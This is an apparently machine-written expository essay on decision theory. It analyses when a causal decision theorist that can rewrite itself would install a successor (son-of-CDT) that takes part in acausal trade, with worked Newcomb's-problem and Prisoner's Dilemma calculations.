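# Whether a causal decision theorist would self-modify into an acausal trader

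## Causal decision theory, acausal trade and the choice of a successor

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which means choosing the act whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) calls the academic standard, the agent considers only what each act would cause. It holds fixed anything the act cannot affect because it is in the past or too far away.

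In some situations, agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) end up poorer than agents who follow other rules, and a CDT agent can foresee this. If it can also change how it decides, as a computer program with access to its own source code might, it may have a reason to do so. Changing could allow it to take part in acausal trade, an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect each other. An unmodified CDT agent refuses such exchanges. Whether it would turn itself into an agent that accepts them depends on what the change itself would cause.

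### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Some time ago a predictor, an agent that acts on a forecast of what another agent will choose, made a forecast about her. It put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Then it went away. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set its accuracy at 99%.

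A CDT agent takes both boxes. Let p be her probability that box B is full. She expects p × $1,000,000 if she takes only box B, and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she takes both. Her choice now cannot change p, so she expects $1,000 more from taking both, whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so box B is nearly always empty when a CDT agent opens it.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a good argument for the causal decision theorist's choice to take both boxes. A friend who had looked inside box B and wished her well would advise her to take both, whether the box was full or empty. She therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and it would be strange to do something else. Defenders of taking only box B point out that people who do so tend to leave with a million, while those who take both tend to leave with a thousand. Philosophers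 have argued about this for more than fifty years without consensus.

### Intervening and conditioning

The dispute rests on two ways of supposing that something is so. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on an online reference site, illustrates them with the usual pair of sentences. Anyone who knows how Kennedy died should accept that "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did." Here we treat Oswald's innocence as news and revise our other beliefs to fit it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim, since it requires a second gunman who was ready to shoot. To assess it, we keep history as it was up to the shot, change only Oswald's act and work out what would have followed.

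The first operation is conditioning and the second is intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made intervention precise with causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to her act, and another runs from her predisposition to the forecast and from there to the contents of box B. Her act and the contents of the box together determine her payoff.

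Let A be her act and a one of her options. Conditioning on A = a means learning that she does a and updating everything this is evidence about. Learning that she takes one box tells us about her predisposition, and therefore about the forecast and the money. Intervening, written do(A = a), means cutting every arrow into A, setting A to a, and recomputing only what is causally downstream of A, meaning what A affects through some chain of physical causes. The payoff is downstream of her act, but the contents of box B are not, so they keep the probability they had before.

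Conditioning and intervening give very different expected payoffs. Conditional on taking one box, the agent expects 99% of $1,000,000, or $990,000. Conditional on taking both, she expects 1% of $1,001,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or $11,000. Under intervention, taking both is worth $1,000 more, as before. With these payoffs, conditioning favours one box whenever the forecasts are right more than about 50.05% of the time, so the conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

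Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, so an EDT agent calculates with conditional probabilities and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The usual objection is a medical case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent would seemingly have to give up smoking, because abstaining is good news about the lesion, even though it does nothing for her health. The philosopher David Lewis called this managing the news. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, and that smoking adds nothing to it. However, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the same reasoning can lead an EDT agent to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

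Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of rules (timeless, updateless, functional) on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum having a different answer should imagine both displays changing. An LDT agent regards herself and an accurate model of her in the same way. In the functional version, she intervenes on a node for her algorithm's output, and arrows run from that node to her act and to the prediction of it. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion does not compute her decision. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the contrast with CDT slightly differently. On its account, a CDT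 agent considers what would happen if she chose A or B, while a functional decision theorist considers what would happen if A or B were the right choice according to her theory. On either wording, the functional decision theorist has to reason about an algorithm giving an answer that, as a matter of logic, it does not give. Nobody has a general method for drawing the graph this requires, and Yudkowsky and Soares call that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

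### Two islands

Ada and Ben live on separate islands, with no boat, no radio and no line of sight. Ada wants as many gardens as possible across both islands, and Ben wants as many libraries as possible. In a year, Ada can make one garden or five libraries, and Ben can make one library or five gardens. If each works for their own goal, the islands end up with one garden and one library. If each works for the other's goal, the islands end up with five of each. Both would prefer the second outcome, but they have no way to agree to it.

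They might still reach that outcome if each knows the other's situation and way of thinking well enough to predict the other's choice. Suppose that Ben plants gardens if he predicts that Ada will build libraries, and otherwise builds his library. Ada knows this, and his prediction is right with probability r. If she treats her choice as linked to his prediction, she expects 5r gardens from building libraries and 1 + 5(1 − r) from planting her own. Building libraries gives her more expected gardens when r exceeds 0.6. At r = 0.9, she expects 4.5 gardens from building libraries and 1.5 from planting her own. Ben can make the same calculation with the roles reversed. If both act on their calculations, they engage in acausal trade, an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does.

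Suppose instead that Ada is a CDT agent, and let q be her probability that Ben plants gardens. She expects 5q gardens if she builds libraries and 5q + 1 if she plants her own, because her choice has no causal effect on Ben's. Building libraries would leave her with one fewer garden and nothing in return, so she declines the trade. If Ben forecasts her choice well, he declines too.

### The rewrite as an act

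Now give Ada, still a CDT agent, the power to change how she decides before the year begins. She might alter her own mind or build a machine to work in her place. Either way the rewrite produces a successor, an agent with the same goals and possibly another decision procedure. Building a successor is an act and it has effects. The choice of a decision procedure is therefore itself a decision problem, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and a CDT agent can rank successors just as it ranks any other options. The value of a successor s is

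V(s) = Σₒ U(o) · P(o | do(successor = s))

Here s is a candidate successor, such as an agent that keeps using CDT, one that uses CDT except when it meets Newcomb's predictor, or an LDT agent. An outcome o is a full account of how things turn out in every respect that matters to the agent doing the rewriting, and Σₒ sums over all outcomes. U(o) is the utility of o to that agent, and P(o | do(successor = s)) is her probability, at the moment of the rewrite, that o would come about if she installed s. The do() marks an intervention on the rewrite, so she holds fixed everything the rewrite cannot affect and recomputes the rest, including what the successor later does and what other agents do because they have inspected the successor or heard about it.

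The successor's way of evaluating acts enters the right-hand side only through its effects. Ada can therefore install an agent whose reasoning she considers confused, if she expects good results from that confusion. She is still a causal decision theorist when she does so.

Yudkowsky and Soares use two offers to show what this kind of evaluation can distinguish. The first is a device that binds a CDT agent to take one box and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. She accepts eagerly, since the device makes the million far more likely. The second binds her to abstain from smoking in the lesion case. She declines, because it has no influence on whether she falls ill. She therefore distinguishes the two problems when she evaluates commitments, but they look alike to her when she chooses between acts, because in both something outside her control settles the large prize and she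 decides only about a small one.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) makes the same comparison between versions of an agent's source code. A CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem soon, with a predictor that is almost never wrong and has not yet made its forecast. Leaving its algorithm unchanged leads to an empty box B and $1,000, while adding an exception for Newcomb's problem leads to a full box B and $1,000,000. By its present, causal standard, the agent strongly prefers to add the exception. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this shows only that the agent prefers the patched algorithm to the unpatched one, and that some third algorithm might be better than both. He adds that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing decision algorithms in the abstract. V(s) does not fill that gap, because someone still has to supply the list of candidates and the probabilities of the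 situations a successor will meet.

The utility function alone can also settle whether an agent self-modifies. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of its reasoning that no sum of money would persuade it to reason otherwise. Its U values the procedure itself enormously, so V(s) is highest for the agent it already is. The question is interesting only if we assume that the agent cares about gardens or money and regards its decision procedure as a tool.

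Ada's choice depends almost entirely on how likely Ben would be to plant gardens if she installed a successor that builds libraries for him. She can gain from the rewrite if it alters something his forecast depends on. But if his forecast depends on facts about her that predate the rewrite, she loses a garden and nothing changes on his island. The successor that a CDT agent would choose, which the literature calls son-of-CDT, treats these two cases differently.

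### What the agent does, wants and ought to do

What a CDT agent does, what she would want her later self to do, and which choice is rational are three separate questions. In Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes when they are in front of her. A week earlier, before the predictor had studied her, she would have wanted her later self to take one. Neither fact shows which choice is rational without a further premise about how wanting to be a certain kind of agent bears on how one should act. Arbital describes the causal view as having two subjects of study, rational decisions and the algorithm that a rational agent would try to force on its future self. Logical decision theorists think there should be a single subject, while many causal decision theorists are content with two. Even if Ada would build a trader, she could still maintain that trading is irrational.

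Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes she had a different one. By that definition, causal decision theory is reflectively inconsistent for anyone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor. This differs from dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's earlier and later preferences conflict. Causal decision theorists can deny that Newcomb's problem reveals such a conflict, since deciding before the forecast has effects that deciding afterwards lacks. It is much harder for them to deny that an agent using their theory would want a different one.

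Whether a decision theory is reflectively inconsistent depends on the circumstances, and some circumstances would make any theory so. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose whichever of two boxes comes first in the alphabet, and choose it only for that reason. An expected utility maximiser who could rewrite herself would do so at once, but Yudkowsky does not count this against maximising expected utility. He thinks reflective inconsistency counts against a theory only when the problem is fair, meaning roughly that the agent's rewards depend on what she decides and not on how she reached the decision. Whether Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense is part of the dispute about rationality.

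Passing the test proves little by itself. As Arbital notes, a rule of always taking the alphabetically first option would select Alphabetical Decision Theory over both causal and logical decision theory. According to Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, two more serious candidates, son-of-CDT and updateless decision theory, both seem to be reflectively consistent, in different ways. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. An agent using either theory would have no reason, by its own standards, to switch to the other.

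## A predictor who scans the agent before or after the rewrite

To rank successors by V(s), an agent needs a list of candidates and their probabilities. Newcomb's problem provides a simple version of both. Suppose Ada, still a CDT agent, gains the power to rewrite herself at 7am and uses it at once. Her successor will face the two boxes at 9am. The predictor forecasts the successor's choice by scanning Ada's code. Arbital compares a scan at 8am, which would find the new code, with one at 6am, which would find the old code, from which the predictor could still work out what Ada was about to install.

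A CDT agent wants its successor to take only box B if the scan happens at 8am, and both boxes if it happens at 6am. The payoffs are the same as before, and the predictor is right with probability r = 0.99.

### The two scans

If the scan happens at 8am, an arrow runs from the rewrite to the successor's code, and from there through the scan and the forecast to the contents of box B. When Ada intervenes on the rewrite, she has to recompute all of these. If she installs a successor that takes only box B, the predictor expects this with probability r, so

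V(one box) = r × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

If she installs a successor that takes both, box B is full only when the predictor makes a mistake, so

V(both) = (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

The first successor is worth $979,000 more. An EDT agent standing in front of the boxes would get the same two figures by conditioning on her act. Ada gets them by purely causal reasoning, because she is evaluating the rewrite, and the forecast is one of its effects.

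If the scan happens at 6am, Ada's old code affects the outcome both through the forecast, which decides whether box B is full, and through her 7am choice of successor, which decides how many boxes are taken. The rewrite itself has no effect on the forecast. Intervening on the rewrite breaks its link to the old code, so the probability that box B is full stays at p, the value she gave it before. A successor that takes one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and one that takes both is worth $1,000 more, so she installs the one that takes both. The predictor predicted this and left box B empty, so the successor collects $1,000.

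The value of p doesn't change her choice, but it greatly changes how much she expects to earn. Arbital describes a CDT agent who knows that two thirds of people take one box and has not yet worked out her own decision. With p = 2/3, Ada would expect $667,667 from the successor that takes both boxes and $666,667 from the one that takes one box. If she then thought about what the predictor must have concluded from her code, p would drop to about 1%, and her estimate of her earnings would be much more accurate.

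The predictor may know as much at 6am, before the rewrite, as at 8am, after it. Arbital states that "naturally Omega predicts your self-modifications", where Omega is the usual name for the predictor. At 6am it deduces the successor's code from Ada's, while at 8am it reads that code directly, and both methods may be equally reliable. The only difference is whether the forecast would have changed if Ada had installed something else.

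She can also install a successor whose choice depends on when the scan happens. At 7am, she compares the candidates as follows.

| Successor | Value if the scan is at 8am | Value if the scan is at 6am |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Takes only box B after an 8am scan and both after a 6am scan | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

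The last candidate, the simplest form of son-of-CDT, does at least as well as the others in both columns, so Ada installs it.

### Binding oneself in advance

Defenders of CDT accept the 8am result. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that taking both boxes is clearly right, but he calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one box before the prediction should do so. Philosophers call this binding. Schwarz describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

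A rewrite can achieve the same result with an agent that still makes decisions, which makes it more robust than cruder methods. Arbital's example of such a method is an assistant with a gun. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent might pay $100, or even $100,000, for the assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot her if she doesn't leave box A behind. Once the boxes are in front of her, she would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. If the predictor foresees the second payment, it leaves box B empty and the first payment is wasted. Ada's successor would not want to undo the arrangement, because leaving box A behind is the right choice by its own standards.

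Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's (2004) defence of standard decision theory, which holds that a decision rule is not to blame for disasters that befall only users who cannot bind themselves. Meacham thinks we should reject this claim. Even if we accept it, it helps CDT only with the 8am scan, where Ada can expect her million as soon as she is able to bind herself. If the scan is at 6am, she still ends up with $1,000 however firmly she binds herself afterwards. To cover that case, a defender would have to say that only the power to bind oneself before the prediction counts.

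### A successor that can see the money

Ada wouldn't install an EDT agent, even though the 8am figures match those of one. A version of the problem with two transparent boxes, which Arbital credits to Gary Drescher, shows why. The predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing that box B is full. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about money she can already see. She concludes that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Schwarz found that many of his one-boxing undergraduates would take one box even here. They argued that committing to one box makes the million likely to be there.

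Ada can use the same argument at 7am if the scan comes at 8am. Consider a successor that leaves box A behind when it sees that box B is full, and takes the $1,000 when it sees that box B is empty. It finds the million with probability 0.99, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. An EDT successor would be worth only $11,000. Ada therefore wants a successor that will turn down a certain $1,000 even when it can see the million, although neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would turn it down.

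Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure and needs no superhuman predictor. A traveller is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take her to town if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival, and nobody could enforce the promise. A CDT agent knows that she won't pay once she is safe, and the driver can see it in her face, so he leaves her there. If she could rewrite herself before he looked at her, she would install a successor that pays. If instead the driver misjudged her and took her to town, and she could rewrite herself only on arrival, she would install a successor that keeps the money.

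### When the successor cannot date the scan

So far the successor has known when the scan took place. Suppose now that it can't find out, and that Ada gives probability q to a scan after the rewrite and 1 − q to a scan before it. The successor has to do the same thing in both cases. The two candidates are worth

V(one box) = q × r × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000

V(both) = q × (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

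The terms containing p are identical and cancel, which leaves

V(one box) − V(both) = q(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

With r = 0.99, the gain from installing a one-boxer is $980,000 × q − $1,000, which is positive once q exceeds about 0.1%. The agent loses $20 if q is exactly 0.1%, but gains $8,800 at 1% and $489,000 at 50%. A CDT agent who is almost certain that the predictor has already scanned her should therefore still install a successor that takes one box, as long as the chance that it hasn't is above that threshold.

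Here r is the accuracy of a forecast based on the new code. The accuracy of a forecast based on the old code doesn't affect the calculation, so even an infallible predictor gives Ada no reason to install a one-boxer if it scanned her before the rewrite. The threshold for q is 0.001/(2r − 1), which rises as the forecast becomes less accurate, from 0.5% at r = 0.6 to 5% at r = 0.51. It reaches 100% at r = 0.5005, and below that accuracy Ada prefers the successor that takes both boxes even if the scan is certain to come after the rewrite.

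These thresholds are low because the prize in box B is a thousand times larger than the one in box A. If box A held $500,000, q would have to exceed 51% even with r = 0.99. With the original prizes and q above the threshold, Ada would pay at most (1 − q) × $1,000 for her successor to learn when the scan took place. In many realistic settings, a successor would be unsure what a predictor's forecast was based on. It would then behave almost exactly as an LDT agent does if the difference between the prizes were this large.

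### Causal dependence and clock time

According to Arbital, logical decision theorists generally think that son-of-CDT works out to "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". This summary is useful, but it is wrong if 7am means a time on the clock, because the derivation depended on whether the forecast would have been different if Ada had installed a different successor.

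Suppose the predictor scans Ada at 6am, she rewrites her code at 7am, and the predictor first looks at the scan at 8:30. It deduces from the scan what she will have installed and fills box B or leaves it empty accordingly. Although it makes the forecast after the rewrite, the forecast depends only on her old code, so her successor should take both boxes. If the predictor had read the new code instead, the successor should take only box B. The successor therefore needs to know how the predictor arrived at its forecast as well as what the forecast was about.

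The predictor might have both scans. Which one counts depends on what it would do if they disagreed. If it would trust the 8am scan, then installing a different successor would have changed the forecast, as with an ordinary late scan. If it would trust its earlier deduction and dismiss the 8am scan as an error, then that scan makes no difference to Ada.

If the predictor is far away, its forecast can also come after the rewrite without depending on it. Suppose someone scans Ada at 6am and transmits the result to a predictor one light-hour away. The scan arrives at 7am, the predictor makes its forecast at 7:30, and its instruction to fill or empty box B arrives back at 8:30, in time for the successor's choice at 9am. No signal from the 7am rewrite can reach the predictor before 8am, so the rewrite cannot affect the forecast, although the forecast comes later by Ada's clock. Her successor therefore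 takes both boxes. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about whether the forecast or the rewrite came first. The summary in terms of 7am would then have no definite meaning, but all observers would agree that neither event could have affected the other. The same reasoning applies to partners so distant that no signal from the rewrite ever reaches them.

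Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives a more careful formulation, in which the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. Even this needs a little care, because a forecast gives Ada's successor a reason to take one box only if it depends on which successor she installs. Suppose the noise of Ada's typing wakes the predictor, which then makes its forecast from the 6am scan. The forecast is causally downstream of the rewrite, because the predictor would otherwise have slept on. But the noise would have been the same whatever she typed, so the forecast doesn't depend on her choice of successor.

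Let f₁ be the probability that box B would be full if Ada installed a one-boxer, and f₂ the probability that it would be full if she installed a two-boxer. She prefers the one-boxer when (f₁ − f₂) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, or equivalently when f₁ − f₂ exceeds 0.001. This difference is 2r − 1 for a late scan and zero for an early scan, the filed scan and the distant predictor.

The dividing moment is when the agent chooses a successor, even if the successor starts running later. Suppose Ada settles on a design at 7:00, the predictor scans her at 7:15, and she finishes typing at 7:30. The predictor finds a half-finished program and an agent with a plan, both of which are effects of the decision at 7:00. Ada therefore judges that the forecast depends on that decision, so she should plan a successor that takes one box.

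### From precommitment to son-of-CDT

The idea developed from a simpler claim about precommitment. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that even causal decision theorists think you should precommit to taking one box if you can do so before the predictor examines you. An AI with free access to its own source code can easily precommit. He concluded that an AI that takes both boxes will rewrite itself to take one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem.

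He then asked what such an AI should do if it expects some problem of this kind but doesn't know which. He answered that it would have to become an agent whose disposition generally earns high rewards on such problems. In that post, he did not discuss what a CDT agent would want from its successor if the predictor had already examined the original agent.

That omission matters because the theory Yudkowsky was working on treats scans from before and after the rewrite the same way. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he described an agent that chooses as though it also controls every simulation of its own computation. A predictor simulates that computation whether it works out the successor's choice from a 6am scan or an 8am one. A timeless agent therefore takes one box in both cases.

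Yudkowsky distinguished early from late scans in online discussions, and the two Arbital articles explain the distinction and name the successor. Given this distinction, his original claim looks like weaker support for self-modification as a cure for CDT. A CDT agent does rewrite itself to do better on Newcomblike problems, but it keeps its old behaviour when the rewrite comes too late to influence the prediction.

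### Successors of the successor

According to Arbital, any agents that Son-of-CDT later builds will all keep the original dividing moment, which is when the CDT agent first wrote code. How each of them treats a predictor depends on whether the predictor's knowledge is causally downstream of that moment.

Suppose that Ada's successor, son-of-CDT, builds another agent at noon, and that this agent meets the boxes at 1pm. At 8am the predictor scanned the successor and worked out what it would build. A CDT agent choosing at noon would treat the 8am forecast as beyond its influence and build an agent that takes both boxes. Son-of-CDT treats the forecast as varying with its choice, because the code that Ada installed at 7am produces that choice and was the basis for the forecast. It therefore builds an agent that takes one box. If the predictor had instead scanned Ada at 6am and traced the consequences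 through both generations, son-of-CDT would build an agent that takes both.

Ada wants it to behave this way because she expects to do best if the dividing moment stays at 7am. When she ranks successors at that time, she considers everything they will later build. If a successor's descendants moved the dividing moment to noon, she would expect to lose $979,000 whenever a predictor scanned one of them between 7am and noon. If they moved it back to 6am, she would expect to lose $1,000 whenever a predictor had scanned her in the hour before the rewrite.

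If son-of-CDT ranks its options, including possible replacements, by the standard Ada used at 7am, it has no reason to rewrite itself again in a way that would change its choices. If some replacement scored higher, Ada would have done better to install that agent, or one that turned into it at the right time. This assumes she considered every candidate and made no mistakes. If she overlooked a faster program, her successor could switch to it, but the dividing moment would stay the same.

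The argument doesn't apply to a CDT agent that has only added an exception for Newcomb's problem. Such an agent still uses CDT for everything else, so when it discovers another kind of problem in which others predict its behaviour, it will want to rewrite itself again. The new problem will have a later dividing moment than Newcomb's. Ada can avoid accumulating dividing moments by installing a general rule, and as Arbital points out, she doesn't need to know in advance which Newcomblike problems her successor will face.

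She also has a reason to hurry. If she postpones the rewrite until 10am and a predictor scans her at 8am, she will treat that scan as beyond her influence when she chooses a successor. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of such a scan in the next hour, waiting that hour costs her about 98 cents on average. That is enough reason to start immediately if she is a machine that can rewrite itself almost for free. Arbital reports a complaint from the computer science side that no sufficiently advanced AI would use CDT for longer than 500 milliseconds.

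Even a small delay in the rewrite can change how the successor behaves. Suppose two CDT agents have the same goals and beliefs, but one rewrites itself at 7am and the other at 10am. If a predictor scans both at 8am and offers them the boxes at 11am, the first agent's successor takes one box and the second agent's takes both. Son-of-CDT is therefore a family of programs, one for each possible rewrite, and two of these programs can permanently differ in how they handle the same kind of problem because of a single past event.

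### Why not install an LDT agent?

This design earns Ada an extra $1,000 after an early scan, but it is much more complicated than an LDT agent, which takes one box after either scan. Agents who take one box usually leave with a million dollars. Ada wants money and can install any agent she likes, so it seems that by CDT's own standards she should install the LDT agent, because it ends up richest.

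To test this argument, suppose a predictor scans a thousand CDT agents at 6am. Ten of them have a fault in their memory that will make them install LDT agents at 7am. The predictor notices the fault and fills their boxes. If we ignore its occasional errors, the ten LDT successors leave with $1,000,000 each and the other 990 successors leave with $1,000 each. Installing an LDT agent is therefore correlated with getting $1,000,000.

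That correlation affects P(box B is full | successor = LDT), but V(s) uses P(box B is full | do(successor = LDT)), and the intervention breaks the connection between the fault and the successor. The predictor filled those ten boxes because of the fault. By causal reasoning, if one of the ten agents had installed a two-boxer at 7am, its box would still have been full, and it would have earned $1,001,000. If one of the other 990 had installed an LDT agent, its box would still have been empty, and it would have earned nothing. The argument for the richer successor uses an ordinary conditional probability where V(s) requires an intervention. An EDT agent could accept that argument at 7am, but Ada is not an EDT agent.

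If installing an LDT agent would lead the predictor to revise its forecast, then the forecast depends on the rewrite, and Ada should install one-boxing behaviour. But the predictor has then in effect scanned her after the rewrite, and son-of-CDT also takes one box in that case.

The argument is partly right. If x is the probability that the successor will face a Newcomb's problem based on an early scan, the exception for early scans is worth x × $1,000 to Ada. If nobody could have scanned her before 7am, x is zero, and she might as well install a plain LDT agent. She might also do so if the exception were hard to write or likely to contain a bug. But if a blackmailer, for example, has already read the old code, a successor that ignores the dividing moment could cost her much more than $1,000 by her own reckoning.

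LDT agents don't end up richer in every situation either. In a case from Arbital, a $20 bill lies in the street, and Omega would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm in particular produced the decision to pick it up. An LDT agent leaves the bill alone. A CDT agent picks it up, and no one is harmed, since Omega cares only about what the LDT algorithm does. Son-of-CDT would also pick it up, because the bombing would have happened before the rewrite. The case is contrived, and logical decision theorists call it unfair, but Ada still counts the $20 if she expects to walk down that street.

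### Rewards for running a particular algorithm

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B based on what an agent will choose, regardless of how it reaches that choice. Arbital describes a hypothetical being, Upsilon, who fills box B only for agents that choose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. An agent that one-boxes for any other reason finds the box empty.

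Suppose that Ada expects to meet Upsilon, who will read her successor's code after the rewrite with probability q and identify the algorithm correctly with probability r. Let L be what she expects to lose by having her successor choose alphabetically, including the $1,000 in box A. She gains from installing an alphabetical agent if q(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 is greater than L. This is the earlier formula with L in place of the $1,000. L could be enormous if the successor must choose a medical treatment or a place to live. If the successor will exist only for the morning and has nothing else to decide, L is about $1,000, and Ada should install the alphabetical agent even though no decision theorist would recommend its way of making decisions.

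A more extreme case is a patron who pays a million dollars to any agent that runs the alphabetical algorithm, whatever it then does. Ada could earn this reward only by changing her algorithm, not by any choice in front of the boxes. As before, whether she makes that change depends on what she would lose by it and on whether it comes before the patron examines her. If the patron examined her at 6am and will not look again, installing an alphabetical agent gains her nothing.

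She would look for ways to reduce L. Her successor might follow the alphabet until 10am and then switch to a better procedure, or it might identify the best option and relabel it so that it comes first. Whether either trick works depends on what the patron counts as an alphabetical agent.

Rewards and penalties of this kind can also make her abandon CDT when its choices are good. Arbital's Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer regardless of what they choose. If Omicron inspects agents after 7am, Ada should install another algorithm, even one that makes all the same choices as CDT. Describing son-of-CDT as LDT about some correlations and CDT about others therefore assumes that nobody rewards or punishes agents for the algorithm they run, regardless of their choices. A CDT agent that expects to meet Upsilon or Omicron may want a successor that fits neither half of that description.

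## Copies and partners who can read the new code

In a trade, unlike in Newcomb's problem, both sides want something from each other, and each must decide what to give based on what it expects to get. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Brams and Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that the game closely resembles Newcomb's problem when the two players are alike.

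### Copies made before and after the rewrite

Suppose someone copies Ada at 6am, creating a twin with the same code and memories. Each cares only about her own payoff. At 7am both gain the power to rewrite themselves and use it immediately, without seeing what the other installs. Their successors play the Prisoner's Dilemma at 9am.

Let p be Ada's probability that her twin's successor will cooperate. If Ada installs a successor that cooperates, it gets 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so she expects 2p. If she installs one that defects, it gets 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so she expects 2p + 1. Her rewrite has no effect on her twin's, so p is the same in both calculations and she installs the successor that defects. Her twin does the same, and each successor gets 1.

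As Arbital points out, the two successors now have identical decision theories. They still defect, even if they know this. At 7am, Ada could have been certain that she and her twin would install the same thing. But she also believed that if she had installed a cooperator, her twin would still have installed a defector. Their choices match because of the code they shared at 6am, which neither rewrite can affect.

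*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the opposing argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two rational players in the same situation will reach the same answer, just as two good students do when they add up the same numbers. They will therefore either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, so both should cooperate. Ada can agree that the answers will match and still reject that conclusion.

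If the copying happens at 8am, after the rewrite, Ada's choice of successor determines both its move and its copy's. The successor gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so Ada installs one that cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can rewrite itself both before and after someone copies it. A CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate if it can do so before the copying. If it can rewrite itself only afterwards, it leaves itself unchanged and defects. Its goals are the same at both times, but after the copying it treats its copy's behaviour as fixed.

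Cooperation can be the better move even if the copying is imperfect. If an 8am copy makes the same move as the successor with probability r, cooperation is worth 2r and defection is worth r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r. Cooperation is better when r exceeds 75%. At 90%, cooperation is worth 1.8 and defection is worth 1.2.

Ada's successor might meet its own 8am copy and her twin's successor on the same day. It should cooperate with the first and defect against the second, although all three run the same program. It can tell them apart only if it knows which rewrite each came from. So "7am" in the description of son-of-CDT refers to a particular rewrite, and Ada's and her twin's are different rewrites even though they happened at the same time.

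If the successor can't tell which copy it is facing, Ada has to choose one move for both cases. Cooperating gains 1 against a later copy and loses 1 against an earlier one, so she installs cooperation if the opponent is more than 50% likely to be a later copy. The corresponding threshold in Newcomb's problem was about 0.1%.

### What the partner knows

As in Newcomb's problem, Ada's choice depends on how much the other side's response would vary with the successor she installs. Let g₁ be the probability that the partner would cooperate if Ada installed a cooperator, and g₂ the probability that it would cooperate if she installed a defector. Then

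V(cooperator) = 2g₁

V(defector) = 2g₂ + 1

and Ada installs the cooperator if g₁ − g₂ is greater than ½. For the 6am twin, g₁ and g₂ both equal p, so the difference is zero. For a perfect 8am copy, the difference is 1. The partner's similarity to Ada and its age matter only if they affect this difference.

Ben is not a copy of Ada, and he was alive long before the rewrite. Suppose he reads her successor's code at 8am and cooperates if and only if he expects it to cooperate. If he is right with probability r, then g₁ = r and g₂ = 1 − r, and Ada installs a cooperator when r exceeds 75%. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. A CDT agent has good reason to become a cooperator if the programmers read the new code and return whatever cooperation they expect, but not if they rely on their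 notes about the old code.

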